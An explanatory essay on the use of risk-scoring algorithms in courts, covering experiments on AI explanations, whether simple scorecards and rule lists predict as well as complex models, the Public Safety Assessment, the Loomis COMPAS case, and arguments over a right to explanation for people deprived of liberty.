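People's opinions of a decision process also depend heavily on whether the outcome favours them. In an online experiment with 929 participants, Pfeuffer varied the outcome of an AI system's resource allocation and how transparent the system was about it. Whether the outcome was favourable was the strongest single predictor of how fair people thought the system was, how much they trusted it and how readily they accepted it. If a court surveyed defendants to evaluate its explanations, their answers would therefore partly reflect whether they had been released.

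### Better-designed explanations

Defenders of explanations can reply that many of these experiments tested poor designs. Readers unsurprisingly agree with the AI's answer when the explanation gives only the evidence for it. A contrastive explanation also gives the evidence for the alternative, such as the words that suggest a review is negative when the AI has called it positive.

Bansal and colleagues tested this idea by comparing an AI that always explained its two most likely answers with one that did so only when its confidence was low. The second version made people less inclined to follow the AI when it was unsure, as intended, but didn't significantly improve their final accuracy. Doubting the AI's answer helps only if the person can then work out the right one. Even replacing the computer-generated highlights with ones chosen by a person made no significant difference. The 2026 meta-analysis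 also found no significant difference in performance between types of explanation.

Drawing attention to the case itself worked better. In their last experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed some participants a note saying that an apartment was unusual. The disadvantage of seeing the formula then almost disappeared, which suggests that the numbers had distracted people from the apartment. In another experiment, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than those who saw it in the first two experiments. A court could try both by marking unusual records and having the judge write down a provisional decision before seeing the score.

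Letting people ask their own questions may help too. Lakkaraju and Bastani gave six of their law students a tool that could show, for example, how the bail model treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. The sample is tiny, and the students had already said race was a feature they cared about.

The most encouraging result comes from two experiments in *Knowing (Not) to Know* (von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues, 2025). Experts could make each prediction in their field themselves or delegate it to an AI, and they could earn more by performing well. Those who had first received an explanation of the AI's overall logic became better at judging their own ability, so they delegated more often and chose better which predictions to delegate. A judge normally can't delegate a detention decision, but might use the same self-knowledge to decide how much weight to give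 a score.

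## Whether a simple model costs accuracy

If a simple model predicts as well as a complex one, a court can use the simple one and see directly how it reaches a decision, instead of relying on LIME or SHAP. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) argues that complex models predict no better than simple ones on many tables of data about people, including those used for bail, parole and loan decisions. The evidence mostly supports this for courts but is more mixed for credit.

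### Scorecards, rule lists and additive models

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses three points scorecards, which Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) sets out in full:

| Fact | Missing court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Current offence is violent | – | – | 2 |
| Current offence is violent and age is 20 or younger | – | – | 1 more |
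| Pending charge at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Any prior conviction | 1 | – | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior violent convictions | – | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | 1 for one or two, 2 for more |
| Missed court in the past two years | 2 for once, 4 for more | 1 for once, 2 for more | – |
| Missed court more than two years ago | 1 | – | – |
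| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |

The first two totals convert to the 1-to-6 scales, and four or more points for a new violent arrest produce the violence flag.

Suppose Sam is 24, missed one court date last year, and has no convictions and no violent charge. The missed date adds 2 points to Sam's score for missing court, which converts to 3 on the scale, and 1 point to the score for a new arrest, which converts to 2. If the missed date is a clerical error, both scaled scores should be 1. Sam's lawyer can work this out from the tables. Court staff must use software, because Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) prohibits scoring by hand to avoid human error. But every report has to list the person's results on all nine factors, so the lawyer can check them.

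A scorecard can include a combination of facts if the developer gives the combination its own row, as the PSA does for a violent offence at 20 or younger. The invented pre-trial model fits on a two-row scorecard that gives 2 points to a defendant who is under 25 and has also missed a court date, and 1 point for a pending charge. It flags anyone with 2 or more points.

A rule list is a series of if-then rules, and the first one that applies decides the case. A program called CORELS searches for the list with the best balance between accuracy and length, and proves that no other list does better on the training data. In their reply to the company behind COMPAS, Rudin and colleagues give a model from CORELS that predicts rearrest:

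1. If the person is a man aged 19 or 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The simple model isn't recommended for use, but its faults are easy to see. It predicts arrest for a 20-year-old man with a clean record but not for a 20-year-old woman with the same record.

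Additive models such as the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), which Microsoft Research developed, handle numbers like age more finely, with curves instead of a few points. Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, describe how an EBM learns its curves. The program goes through the features in turn, many times over, and fits a small tree to one feature at a time to correct the errors that remain. It then averages the curves from several runs on different samples of the data. The result has the form

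log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *β* + Σ *f*(*i*) + Σ *f*(*i*, *j*)

where *p* is the predicted probability, *β* is a starting value, *f*(*i*) is the value of feature *i*'s curve for this person, and *f*(*i*, *j*) is the value for a pair of features. In an invented example, Sam's prediction might add up like this:

| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Starting value | −1.0 |
| Age 24 | +0.3 |
| One missed court date | +0.6 |
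| No pending charge | −0.2 |
| Age 24 together with one missed date | +0.5 |
| **Total** | **+0.2, a probability of 55%** |

The model computes its prediction from these numbers, so they need no fidelity test. But an EBM with 40 features would give Sam at least 40 of them, so the explanation would be exact but long.

### Why there is often a good simple model

The statistician Leo Breiman noticed that very different models often predict the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film with four different accounts of one murder. The Rashomon set contains every model of a given type that performs almost as well as the best one.

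Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, set out assumptions under which this set must contain simple models. The argument, as Rudin, Zhong and colleagues present it, goes like this:

1. Assume that the good complex models fill a large region in the space of possible models.
2. Assume that every complex model has a simple one within some distance *δ*, meaning that the two give similar outputs.
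3. Fit as many balls of radius *δ* as possible into the region of good models without letting them overlap.
4. Each ball contains a simple model, so there are at least as many good simple models as balls.

The conclusion follows from the assumptions, but they don't hold for every problem. In support of the second assumption, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues point out that a single deeper tree can reproduce any collection of boosted trees, and that a shallow tree can come close to a deep one that hasn't overfitted the training data. How close depends on the problem, and a tree that matches a complex model closely enough could be too large to read.

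The first assumption is more plausible when outcomes are hard to predict. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, show how random outcomes lead developers to use simpler models. Randomness makes a flexible model more likely to learn chance patterns in its training data and then do badly on new cases. Developers who notice this restrict themselves to simpler models, a larger share of which perform about equally well.

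The invented model illustrates why a simple rule loses less accuracy when outcomes are noisy. Suppose the model's scores are the true chances that people will miss their next hearing. Even the best yes/no predictions are right for only 70% of people, since someone with a score of 0.6 still has a 40% chance of attending. A rule that flags anyone with at least two of the three features disagrees with the model about a quarter of defendants, but is right 65% of the time. If the model's decisions were always right, the same rule would be right 75% of the time, so using it would reduce accuracy by 25 percentage points instead of 5.

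Rudin, Zhong and colleagues tested several models on 23 features from loan applicants' credit histories. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random person who defaults higher than a random person who doesn't, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1.

| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 0.789 |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% | 0.792 |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 0.801 |
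| Two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 0.806 |

The credit-scoring company FICO released this data for a contest in explaining black boxes, but predicting the outcomes did not require a black box. A single tree with seven endpoints was right about 72% of the time, and so was an additive model with 11 features and no pair terms. However, the models used the data differently. Scrambling one feature, an outside estimate of the applicant's risk, raised the boosted trees' error by 18% but the two-layer additive model's by only 1%.

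Finding a good simple model, even if one exists, can take more computing than fitting a complex one. Newer programs can list all the good small trees for a dataset, and one display showed the 1,365 best for the COMPAS data. A court could search such a list for a tree that doesn't use sex as an input.

### Predicting reoffending

Most of the early evidence concerns rearrest within two years and uses ProPublica's data from Broward County. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino and colleagues, 2017) compared rule lists from CORELS with COMPAS. *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) showed that a formula with two features did about as well as COMPAS. The features were age and number of previous convictions, according to Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018).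 *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated part of Dressel and Farid's work with its own logistic regression.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 65% | Lin and colleagues |
| COMPAS | 66.0% | Angelino and colleagues |
| Rule lists from CORELS | 66.5% | Angelino and colleagues |
| Age and previous convictions | 67% | Route Fifty |
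| Logistic regression | 68% | Lin and colleagues |

The test samples differed, so a gap of a point or two in accuracy is weak evidence that one model is better. According to Rudin and colleagues, the COMPAS score for violent reoffending uses at most 26 of COMPAS's 137 features, so Dressel and Farid exaggerated the difference when they compared their two features with all 137.

These comparisons say little about complexity, because the company has described COMPAS as a logistic regression on a few transformed features.

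Two other studies compared readable models with genuinely complex ones. In *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction*, Zeng, Ustun and Rudin (2015) used records of 33,796 people who left prison in 15 American states in 1994. Their program, SLIM, searches for the small whole-number points that make a scorecard as accurate as possible. Its scorecards were as accurate as the best black-box models on many of the six outcomes tested. Older programs for building single decision trees did worse, so a developer can't assume that every simple method will be as accurate. The records also had little on education and nothing on employment history, so the complex models had less information to use.

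Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism Prediction*, used pre-trial records from Broward County and Kentucky to predict six types of crime over six months and two years, counting only new charges that led to a conviction. Black-box models were not significantly better than readable models on any of the twelve problems. The readable models were generally more accurate than COMPAS and the PSA, but models fitted in one place tended to do worse in the other. A court that uses the PSA might therefore gain more by fitting a new scorecard to local records than by switching to a complex model.

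Rudin worked on both of these studies and on CORELS, so much of this evidence comes from one research group. However, the review *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice* also found that logistic regression and more complex methods such as random forests predict reoffending about equally well.

Lin and colleagues showed that models can differ even when their accuracy is similar. Only 11% of defendants in one of their Broward County samples were rearrested for a violent crime. COMPAS was right 89% of the time, the same as predicting that nobody would be rearrested. They also used records from another risk tool, the LSI-R, which covers subjects like work, education and drug use. Giving their logistic regression ten more facts about each person hardly changed its accuracy, because few people had a risk above 50%, so the best guess for nearly everyone was still "no". But the extra facts did improve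 its AUC, which measures how well a model ranks people by risk.

This undermines the idea that age and previous convictions are all a court needs. The model that improved was a logistic regression, which is readable, so the result is not evidence against readable models.

### Credit and health in 2026

The strongest recent evidence that a simple model can be less accurate comes from lending. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compares 33 methods on 14 loan datasets. TabPFN-3, a tabular foundation model, had the highest average AUC at 0.764. CatBoost, a program for boosted trees, reached 0.750, and logistic regression reached 0.715. TabPFN-3 beat logistic regression on all 14 datasets and CatBoost on 13.

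But logistic regression is one of the simplest readable models, since it normally gives each numeric input a straight-line effect. Baesens and colleagues didn't test an EBM or any other additive model with curves, so part of the gap may come from the straight lines. This seems to have happened in a benchmark on census income data that Liyanage and Thayasivam reproduce, where logistic regression had an AUC of 0.907, boosted trees 0.927 and an EBM 0.928. The benchmark comes from the documentation of the software that includes the EBM, so the people who ran it had an interest in the result.

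TabPFN-3's lead over CatBoost was larger when data was scarce or defaults were rare, which could matter to a small court with few past cases. It also underestimated the default rate on every dataset, by an average of 1.4 percentage points, while logistic regression was almost exactly right overall. A court that sets its threshold at a 45% chance of a missed hearing would have to correct such an error before using the threshold.

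In a September 2026 audit of heart-attack screening, Bin Tareaf and colleagues compared ten models, from logistic regression to tabular foundation models, and found that the choice of features mattered far more than the choice of model. With all 39 features, every model had an AUC of about 0.89, as in much of the earlier literature. But two of those features, a previous diagnosis of angina or heart disease and a chest scan, may be consequences of the heart attack that the model is supposed to detect, a fault called target leakage. A court tool would have the same fault if it predicted missed hearings from warrants that courts issue after people miss them.

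| Model | AUC with all features | AUC without the two leaking features |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.891 | 0.841 |
| EBM | 0.893 | 0.843 |
| CatBoost | 0.893 | 0.844 |
| TabICL, a tabular foundation model | 0.893 | 0.844 |

Removing the two features reduced every model's performance by about 0.05, but the ten models then differed from one another by less than 0.005. The EBM scored 88,413 people in 0.1 seconds, while TabICL took 19 minutes. All the models did almost as well on the following year's survey without refitting.

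### What a gap means in people

The rule lists were half a percentage point more accurate than COMPAS, which would mean five more people in every thousand classified correctly. But accuracy typically varied by almost two points from one test sample to another, so the lead could easily be chance.

AUC has no direct conversion, because the number of mistakes depends on how many people the court holds. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 defendants would miss their next hearing if released, and the court holds the 200 with the highest scores. Suppose also that the scores of people who would miss it and people who wouldn't follow two bell curves of equal width. If *d* is the distance between their centres, measured in standard deviations, then AUC = Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With the AUC values from the credit tests, the court would make these mistakes:

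| Model | AUC | Wrongly held | Wrongly released |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 0.764 | 107 | 107 |
| CatBoost | 0.750 | 111 | 111 |
| Logistic regression | 0.715 | 119 | 119 |
| Choosing at random | 0.5 | 160 | 160 |

On these assumptions, using logistic regression instead of TabPFN-3 would mean that for every thousand defendants, 12 more were wrongly held and 12 more wrongly released. In a court system with 50,000 defendants a year, that is about 600 more of each mistake a year. But more than half of the people held would be held wrongly whichever model the court used. The gap of 0.001 between the EBM and TabICL in the health audit would add about one mistake of each kind for every 3,000 people.

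The gap in the credit tests is larger when measured by the number of wrong predictions. With a threshold tuned separately for each model, TabPFN-3 made 273 wrong predictions per 1,000 loans, CatBoost 287 and logistic regression 334. Logistic regression made more errors partly because its thresholds flagged more borrowers as likely to default. These figures are not evidence that a court would face the same gap, since the studies of reoffending found no consistent advantage for complex models.

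### Images, speech and free text

The case for simple models is much weaker outside tabular data. Baesens and colleagues describe deep neural networks as the undisputed state of the art for language and images. A single pixel or a fraction of a second of sound means almost nothing by itself, so a scorecard has no useful facts to give points for. These problems often have less noise, too. A clear photograph of a handwritten 7 has one right answer, so a wrong prediction can't be put down to chance. Rudin accepts in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) that problems with little noise may have fewer equally good models.

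This limit matters to courts because case files contain police reports, letters and other free text. A comparison based on a table can't show how much predictive information the table leaves out. Even if a language model filled in a scorecard from the file, the scorecard would omit anything it had no entry for. To measure how much accuracy this loses, researchers would have to compare such a scorecard with a model that reads the whole file.

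## The argument for keeping unexplainable models out of decisions about liberty

Even if a complex model predicts better than any simple one, a court may have to refuse it because of what the court owes the people it locks up. The argument for refusing has four premises:

1. The state owes people it deprives of liberty reasons that they can understand and challenge.
2. The reasons have to be the ones on which the decision rests.
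3. Some models allow no simple account that meets these conditions.
4. The state has an acceptable alternative.

The conclusion is that courts, prisons and parole boards should not use such models to decide who loses their liberty.

How strong each premise has to be depends on the others. If a readable model predicts just as well, even a small interest in knowing the reasons is enough, because switching does little harm. If the alternative predicts much worse, the right to reasons has to outweigh the harm done when the court wrongly holds or releases more people. Someone who considers the right absolute doesn't need the fourth premise.

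### Five proposals

In 2017 the AI Now Institute, a New York research group, made an early proposal of this kind in *Let's begin by removing 'black box' algorithms from core public agencies*. It recommended that agencies responsible for criminal justice, health care, welfare and education stop using black boxes, because they raise "serious due process concerns". Due process is the American constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. The recommendation covers any system that nobody has reviewed or validated, whether an agency bought it or built it. At a minimum, outsiders must be able to audit and test the system. An enormous neural network could apparently meet that minimum, so the proposal targets secrecy and lack of testing more than complexity.

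In 2018, a House of Lords committee considered it unacceptable to deploy a system that could substantially affect someone's life unless the system can give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. For deep neural networks, the committee said, this might mean delaying some uses until somebody finds another solution. It also wanted regulators in safety-critical fields to be able to require more transparent AI, "even at the potential expense of power and accuracy". The UK Government's *Government response to House of Lords Artificial Intelligence Select Committee's Report* (2018) quotes these recommendations.

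The UK Government replied that too much emphasis on transparency could discourage the use of AI and deny patients part of their care. Its health department preferred to give people counterfactuals and the weight of each input. The committee's rule would delay hardly any model if such explanations count as full and satisfactory, but no large network will meet it if it requires a complete account that a person can follow.

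Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. This rule would not require anyone to give up accuracy. Selling a black box when such a model exists could count as false advertising. Since companies would lose the income from secret formulas, she suggests paying the creator of an interpretable model a lump sum and then publishing the model. She also offers a weaker rule, under which anyone introducing a black box would have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same problem. This would at least make organisations look for a simple model. Under either rule, somebody has to decide how close two accuracy figures must be to count as equal.

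In *The Right to a Glass Box*, Garrett and Rudin (2024) argue for a presumption that any AI used in criminal cases must be interpretable, unless the government gives strong evidence for an exception. The government would have to show why it needs a model that people can't understand, so a defendant would not have to find a simple model that works equally well. They base this on the constitutional rights to a fair trial and equal protection, and on the rules for expert evidence. They don't claim that courts should use AI at all.

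The most sweeping proposal is in *A Line in the Sand*, a 2025 policy brief by Adler, Antoine and Varshney, which calls for a moratorium on any use of AI in criminal justice that would affect people's liberty or pose a substantial risk of harm. They argue for it because current AI is unreliable and people in custody are especially vulnerable. They do not argue from explainability, so the moratorium would cover even a perfectly explained system. They would still let case managers use AI to summarise notes or find housing for clients. But they also suggest a courtroom tool that estimates the risk prison poses to a particular person, and this could affect someone's liberty as much as a reoffending score.

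The proposals lead to different results for the same models:

| May a court use it? | Secret points table | Published network that a points table can match | Published network that no simple model can match |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Now Institute | No | Yes, if outsiders can test it | Yes, if outsiders can test it |
| House of Lords committee | Only with a full explanation of each decision | Not until it can explain its decisions | Not until it can explain its decisions |
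| Rudin | Not if a published model does as well | No | Yes |
| Garrett and Rudin | Only if the government can justify it | Only if the government can justify it | Only if the government can justify it |
| Adler and colleagues | Not during the moratorium, if it counts as AI | Not during the moratorium | Not during the moratorium |

### Eric Loomis and COMPAS

The best-known court case about an unexplained risk score is the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, and charged him with five offences. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three on the understanding that the judge could still take them into account at sentencing.

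The report prepared for the sentencing judge included a COMPAS assessment. Its three bars showed high scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, for Loomis's risk before trial, his risk of reoffending in general and his risk of violent reoffending. The report warned that the scores were not intended to determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, but the prosecutor asked the judge to use them.

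The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and the risk assessment. The two consecutive sentences totaled six years in prison and five years of supervision.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness testified that the judge could not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. The judge answered that the sentence would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS.

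On appeal, Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS had violated his right to due process in three ways:

- He had a right to a sentence based on accurate information, but could not check the score because Northpointe kept the formula secret.
- He had a right to an individual sentence, but the score was based on data about groups.
- The score took his sex into account.

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three arguments, and no justice dissented. On the first, the court reasoned that Loomis had seen the same scores as the judge and a list of 21 questions and answers about his record, so he could have corrected a wrong answer or offered other evidence that the scores were mistaken. The court contrasted this with *Gardner v. Florida*, in which a judge based a death sentence partly on information that the defendant had "no opportunity to deny or explain".

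On the second, the court held that a score can contribute to an individualized sentence if the judge weighs it with other factors. On the third, it held that including sex made the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on sex in sentencing him. Loomis said COMPAS used sex as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared each offender with others of the same sex.

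The court limited what judges may do with the scores. They may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. A score also may not be the determining factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community. Judges must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any report that includes COMPAS scores must state these limits and give five warnings:

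- The owner has used trade secrecy to withhold how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores come from group data, so they identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares people with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
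- The company developed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

Justice Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was "a significant problem". The justices repeatedly asked the lawyers how it worked and got few answers. Northpointe offered to submit a brief, but the court refused it. Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the strengths and weaknesses of a risk tool on the record.

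Loomis then petitioned the US Supreme Court. The Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Brief in Opposition* (2017) described the issue as whether a judge may consider a risk assessment without basing the sentence on it. The Court declined to hear the case in June 2017, which left the Wisconsin ruling in place.

The Wisconsin court's answer to the first argument addresses which facts went into the score but not how they affected it. Glenn Rodríguez could also read his answers, but he could not find out whether correcting one would change his score.

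Secrecy also made it hard to know what the score added to the judge's other reasons. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin relied on Northpointe's guide, according to which the risk scores depend largely on criminal history. If so, the judge may have counted the same history twice, once directly and once through COMPAS. But Rudin thinks COMPAS doesn't depend heavily on criminal history. If that is right, the score reflected something else, which the judge never identified. Nobody in the courtroom could settle this without the formula, which none of them had.

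According to Rudin, COMPAS would be interpretable if its owner published it, so complexity was not the issue in this case. The third premise is therefore false for COMPAS, and an order to disclose the formula would have answered Loomis's main complaint. The court never had to consider a model whose own developers can't explain how it reaches its scores.

### The tools and the law since Loomis

Garrett and Rudin report that many hundreds of risk-scoring tools are in use in American courts, and that the vast majority show clearly how they score each factor, because government agencies develop and use them. A ban on unexplainable models would not affect these transparent tools.

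Excluding unexplainable models would matter more to police and forensic laboratories, which use software to match faces or separate mixtures of DNA from several people. Garrett and Rudin recount that courts have treated such software inconsistently. A federal judge ordered New York City's medical examiner to disclose the code of its DNA software. Concerns about its accuracy then emerged, and the software went out of use. A Pennsylvania court refused to let independent scientists examine a similar program, reasoning that a company couldn't market it if it were available for free. In 2023 a New Jersey court required prosecutors who rely on facial recognition to tell the defence how the program works and which databases it searched.

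Disclosure can fully reveal how an ordinary program works, but not how a face-matching network does. Police can still check a face match by comparing the photographs and looking for other evidence that the person was at the scene. A prediction that Sam will miss the next hearing can't be checked this way before the judge has to decide.

In 2024 Garrett and Rudin found no American law or bill that required AI to be interpretable, and Colorado's new law leaves out criminal courts. Since February 2025 the EU AI Act has prohibited systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime from profiling or personality traits alone. Tools that support a human assessment of objective facts linked to a crime remain lawful. The rule does not mention complexity, so even a points table could be banned. The American credit circular of 2022, since withdrawn, was closer to the argument for withholding unexplainable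 models, because it depended on whether lenders could give a model's reasons.

### Whether people are owed reasons

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) defends something close to the first premise. One of her examples is a complex, secret model that Washington, D.C. used to identify teachers to fire. Teachers who lost their jobs could find nobody to explain why.

Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. Such a limit is justified if it protects an important and widespread interest from a threat, and does so better than the alternatives and without imposing too great a burden. The interest here is what she calls informed self-advocacy, which includes having a say in the rules, planning one's life around them, and getting mistakes corrected. It matters most in institutions that have power over people and that people cannot avoid, such as criminal courts.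 Someone who doesn't know the rules can't choose to obey them, so punishing that person is illegitimate.

She mainly has in mind explanations of rules and their general effects on the population, which free experts would help people understand. Sam would learn how the court uses missed dates and age, why it does so, and what happens to defendants as a result. If the tool is a points table, Sam could then apply the rule to the court record and find a mistake. If it is a neural network, a general description won't show Sam whether correcting one entry would remove the flag. The first premise therefore has to require more than an explanation of the rules when people can't apply them themselves.

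In *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, Kim and Routledge (2021) also defend the right, but they base it on trust and have businesses in mind. Trust is a less natural basis in a criminal court, because a defendant can't switch to another court the way a customer can switch to another business.

Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, is more sceptical. People want explanations so that they can judge whether a decision was fair, pursue their own goals, or find out whether a system harms society. To serve these aims, an explanation has to identify what made a difference to the decision, in a form that suits the person asking. Often it also has to address reasons, which may be impossible to extract from an opaque system. A right must be worth the burden it imposes, so this difficulty counts against a right to explanation. Taylor proposes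 evaluating opaque systems by their outcomes instead.

This objection is stronger against a duty to explain every system than against a duty to choose systems one can explain. A court that can't get reasons from a network may be able to use a points table instead. If Taylor is right that some systems can't supply reasons, that also supports the third premise. Outcomes are a good way to decide whether to keep a tool, but Sam can't learn from them whether a clerical error caused the flag.

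Karlan and Kugelberg argue in *No right to an explanation* (2025) that in most cases people have no right to most kinds of explanation. They reject, among others, a right to have a specific bureaucratic decision explained. According to MINT's *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*, a summary from their research group, they accept that explanations can sometimes serve important purposes but consider a general right often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. The argument for withholding unexplainable models from decisions about liberty needs only a narrow right for people the state locks up, which someone could accept while denying that a bank owes every applicant an explanation.

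Criminal law already recognises much of this narrow right. In Wisconsin, a judge who doesn't explain the reasoning for a sentence misuses their discretion, and defendants are entitled to review and correct the report the judge relies on. Juries don't have to explain their verdicts, but they decide whether someone committed a particular act, after a trial in which the defence can answer the evidence, while a risk score is about something the person hasn't done.

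### Whether proven reliability is enough

An objection to the second premise is that people don't need to know how a method works if tests show that it works. The philosopher Alex John London made this case for medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and refusing it to patients for that reason would have been foolish. Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that people usually want interpretability as a means to some other goal, such as detecting bias, which they can often achieve in other ways.

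Reliability is necessary. If a points table flagged people for having large feet, a court could tell Sam the exact reason for the flag, but the detention would still be indefensible. The second premise is about giving the real reasons, so the argument must also require that those reasons be good.

But a court can't measure reliability as easily as a drug company can. Suppose it holds 200 of 1,000 defendants and releases the other 800. It finds out which of the 800 come back for their hearings, but it can't find out which of the 200 would have come back if released. A drug trial avoids this problem by assigning treatment at random. To do the same, the court would have to release some people it would otherwise hold.

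A patient can also refuse a drug, and both patient and doctor want the treatment to work. Sam has not agreed to be detained for other people's benefit. A model that is reliable on average can also give the wrong answer about someone whose record is wrong.

Wisconsin did not meet the reliability standard either. When the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the use of COMPAS, nobody had completed a study of how well it predicted reoffending in the state. In California, a 2007 report for the prison department found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. A 2010 validation study there found that the general score met the conventional standard of 0.70 but the violence score did not. Someone who thinks proven reliability is enough should therefore also have objected to using Loomis's score.

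### Models with limits, and models with audits

What a developer provides with a model partly determines whether the model can be explained simply. If the court can run the model, it can give Sam a list of the single changes that would have removed the flag. The list is exactly true even if the model is a large network, and Sam can understand it and challenge its entries. With a proven limit on the model's complexity, the court could also give such answers for ranges of values.

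This makes the third premise false for only some questions about a complex model. Sam can't learn from the list why the network treats a combination of facts as risky, or whether that pattern makes sense. For some defendants, no single change will be enough to change the result, and the smallest group of facts that guarantees the flag may be too large to follow.

A court could withhold individual scores instead of the whole model. If nobody could produce a short explanation of a person's score and check it against the model, the judge would not see that score. The judge would then decide the cases of defendants with complicated records without a score. This does not seem unjust in itself, but it would be a problem if one group lost the benefit of low scores more often than another.

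An audit can show that a tool flags men and women with equal accuracy without giving Sam a reason for the decision that Sam could dispute. Such an audit would satisfy the AI Now Institute, but it would not meet the requirement in the first premise. It also matters who does the audit. Garrett and Rudin describe a case in which New York's highest court accepted DNA software as reliable, although the developer had taken part in many of the validation studies.

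### Simple models and human judges as alternatives

The third and fourth premises often hold for different problems. Simple models have generally predicted reoffending from tabular court records about as well as complex ones, so the fourth premise is plausible there, but most of the tools in use are already simple. Courts and police are more likely to need a complex model for photographs and free text, where a points table will not replace it. The argument is strongest when an agency proposes to buy a neural network for a task where it could use a readable table.

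A short table also has fewer entries that could be wrong. Rudin points out that COMPAS uses more than 130 entries. If each entry has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake. For the nine factors of the Public Safety Assessment, the figure is about 9%. Not every mistake would change a score. The defendant also has fewer entries to check with a short table.

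If no simple model is good enough, the alternative is a judge deciding without a model. John Zerilli and colleagues objected in 2019 that people hold algorithms to a higher standard than human decision-makers. Nobody can inspect a judge's brain, and people often give sincere but mistaken accounts of what influenced them. Refusing a model because it is opaque and then relying on an opaque judge looks inconsistent.

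The usual reply is that judges give reasons that a higher court can review. In Wisconsin, the higher court checks whether the judge explained the sentence, relied on facts in the record and avoided improper factors. If a judge writes that Sam missed a court date, Sam can prove it false. The judge can also read the letter from Sam's hospital and reconsider.

This reply has limits. A defendant who suspects that a judge relied on an unstated reason must prove it by clear and convincing evidence, and Loomis could not prove that the judge relied on his sex. An appeal tests the reasons the judge gave, but it doesn't show whether the judge would have decided differently if the defendant had been a woman. Similarly, a reader of a language model's explanation can test only what the model wrote.

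A court can find out how one entry affects a model's result by changing that entry and running the model again. Models can therefore meet the higher standard more easily than judges can, which is a good reason to apply it to them. A faulty model can also do more damage than a mistaken judge. Wisconsin's prison department chose COMPAS for the whole state in 2012, so an error in its formula could affect people across the state, while one judge's mistaken belief affects only that judge's cases.

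The objection is still a good argument against an absolute ban. If a complex model made far fewer mistakes than judges and no readable model was nearly as accurate, a ban would mean jailing more people who would have returned to court. Durham's HART had no such advantage over custody officers, but a better model might, and an absolute ban would exclude it too.

### Scores that only advise a judge

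Judges may depart from the recommendations of the tools they use, so a court could claim that the judge's reasons are the only reasons for the decision. Chief Justice Roggensack drew a similar distinction in a separate opinion in Loomis's case, writing that a judge may consider a COMPAS score, by observing it and weighing it with other factors, but may not rely on it for the sentence.

Suppose a judge decides 1,000 cases without seeing the scores, then looks at the scores and changes 50 of the decisions. The judge's own reasons fully explain the other 950. In those 50 cases, the score made the difference between release and detention, so an explanation that leaves out how the score was produced is incomplete. A score that never changed a decision would not need explaining, but it also could not improve the court's decisions about whom to detain.

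The limits in the Loomis ruling have the same problem. Judges may not use COMPAS to decide whether an offender goes to prison, but they may use it to divert low-risk offenders from prison. If a judge diverts everyone with a score of 4 or less, an otherwise identical offender with a score of 5 goes to prison because of the score.

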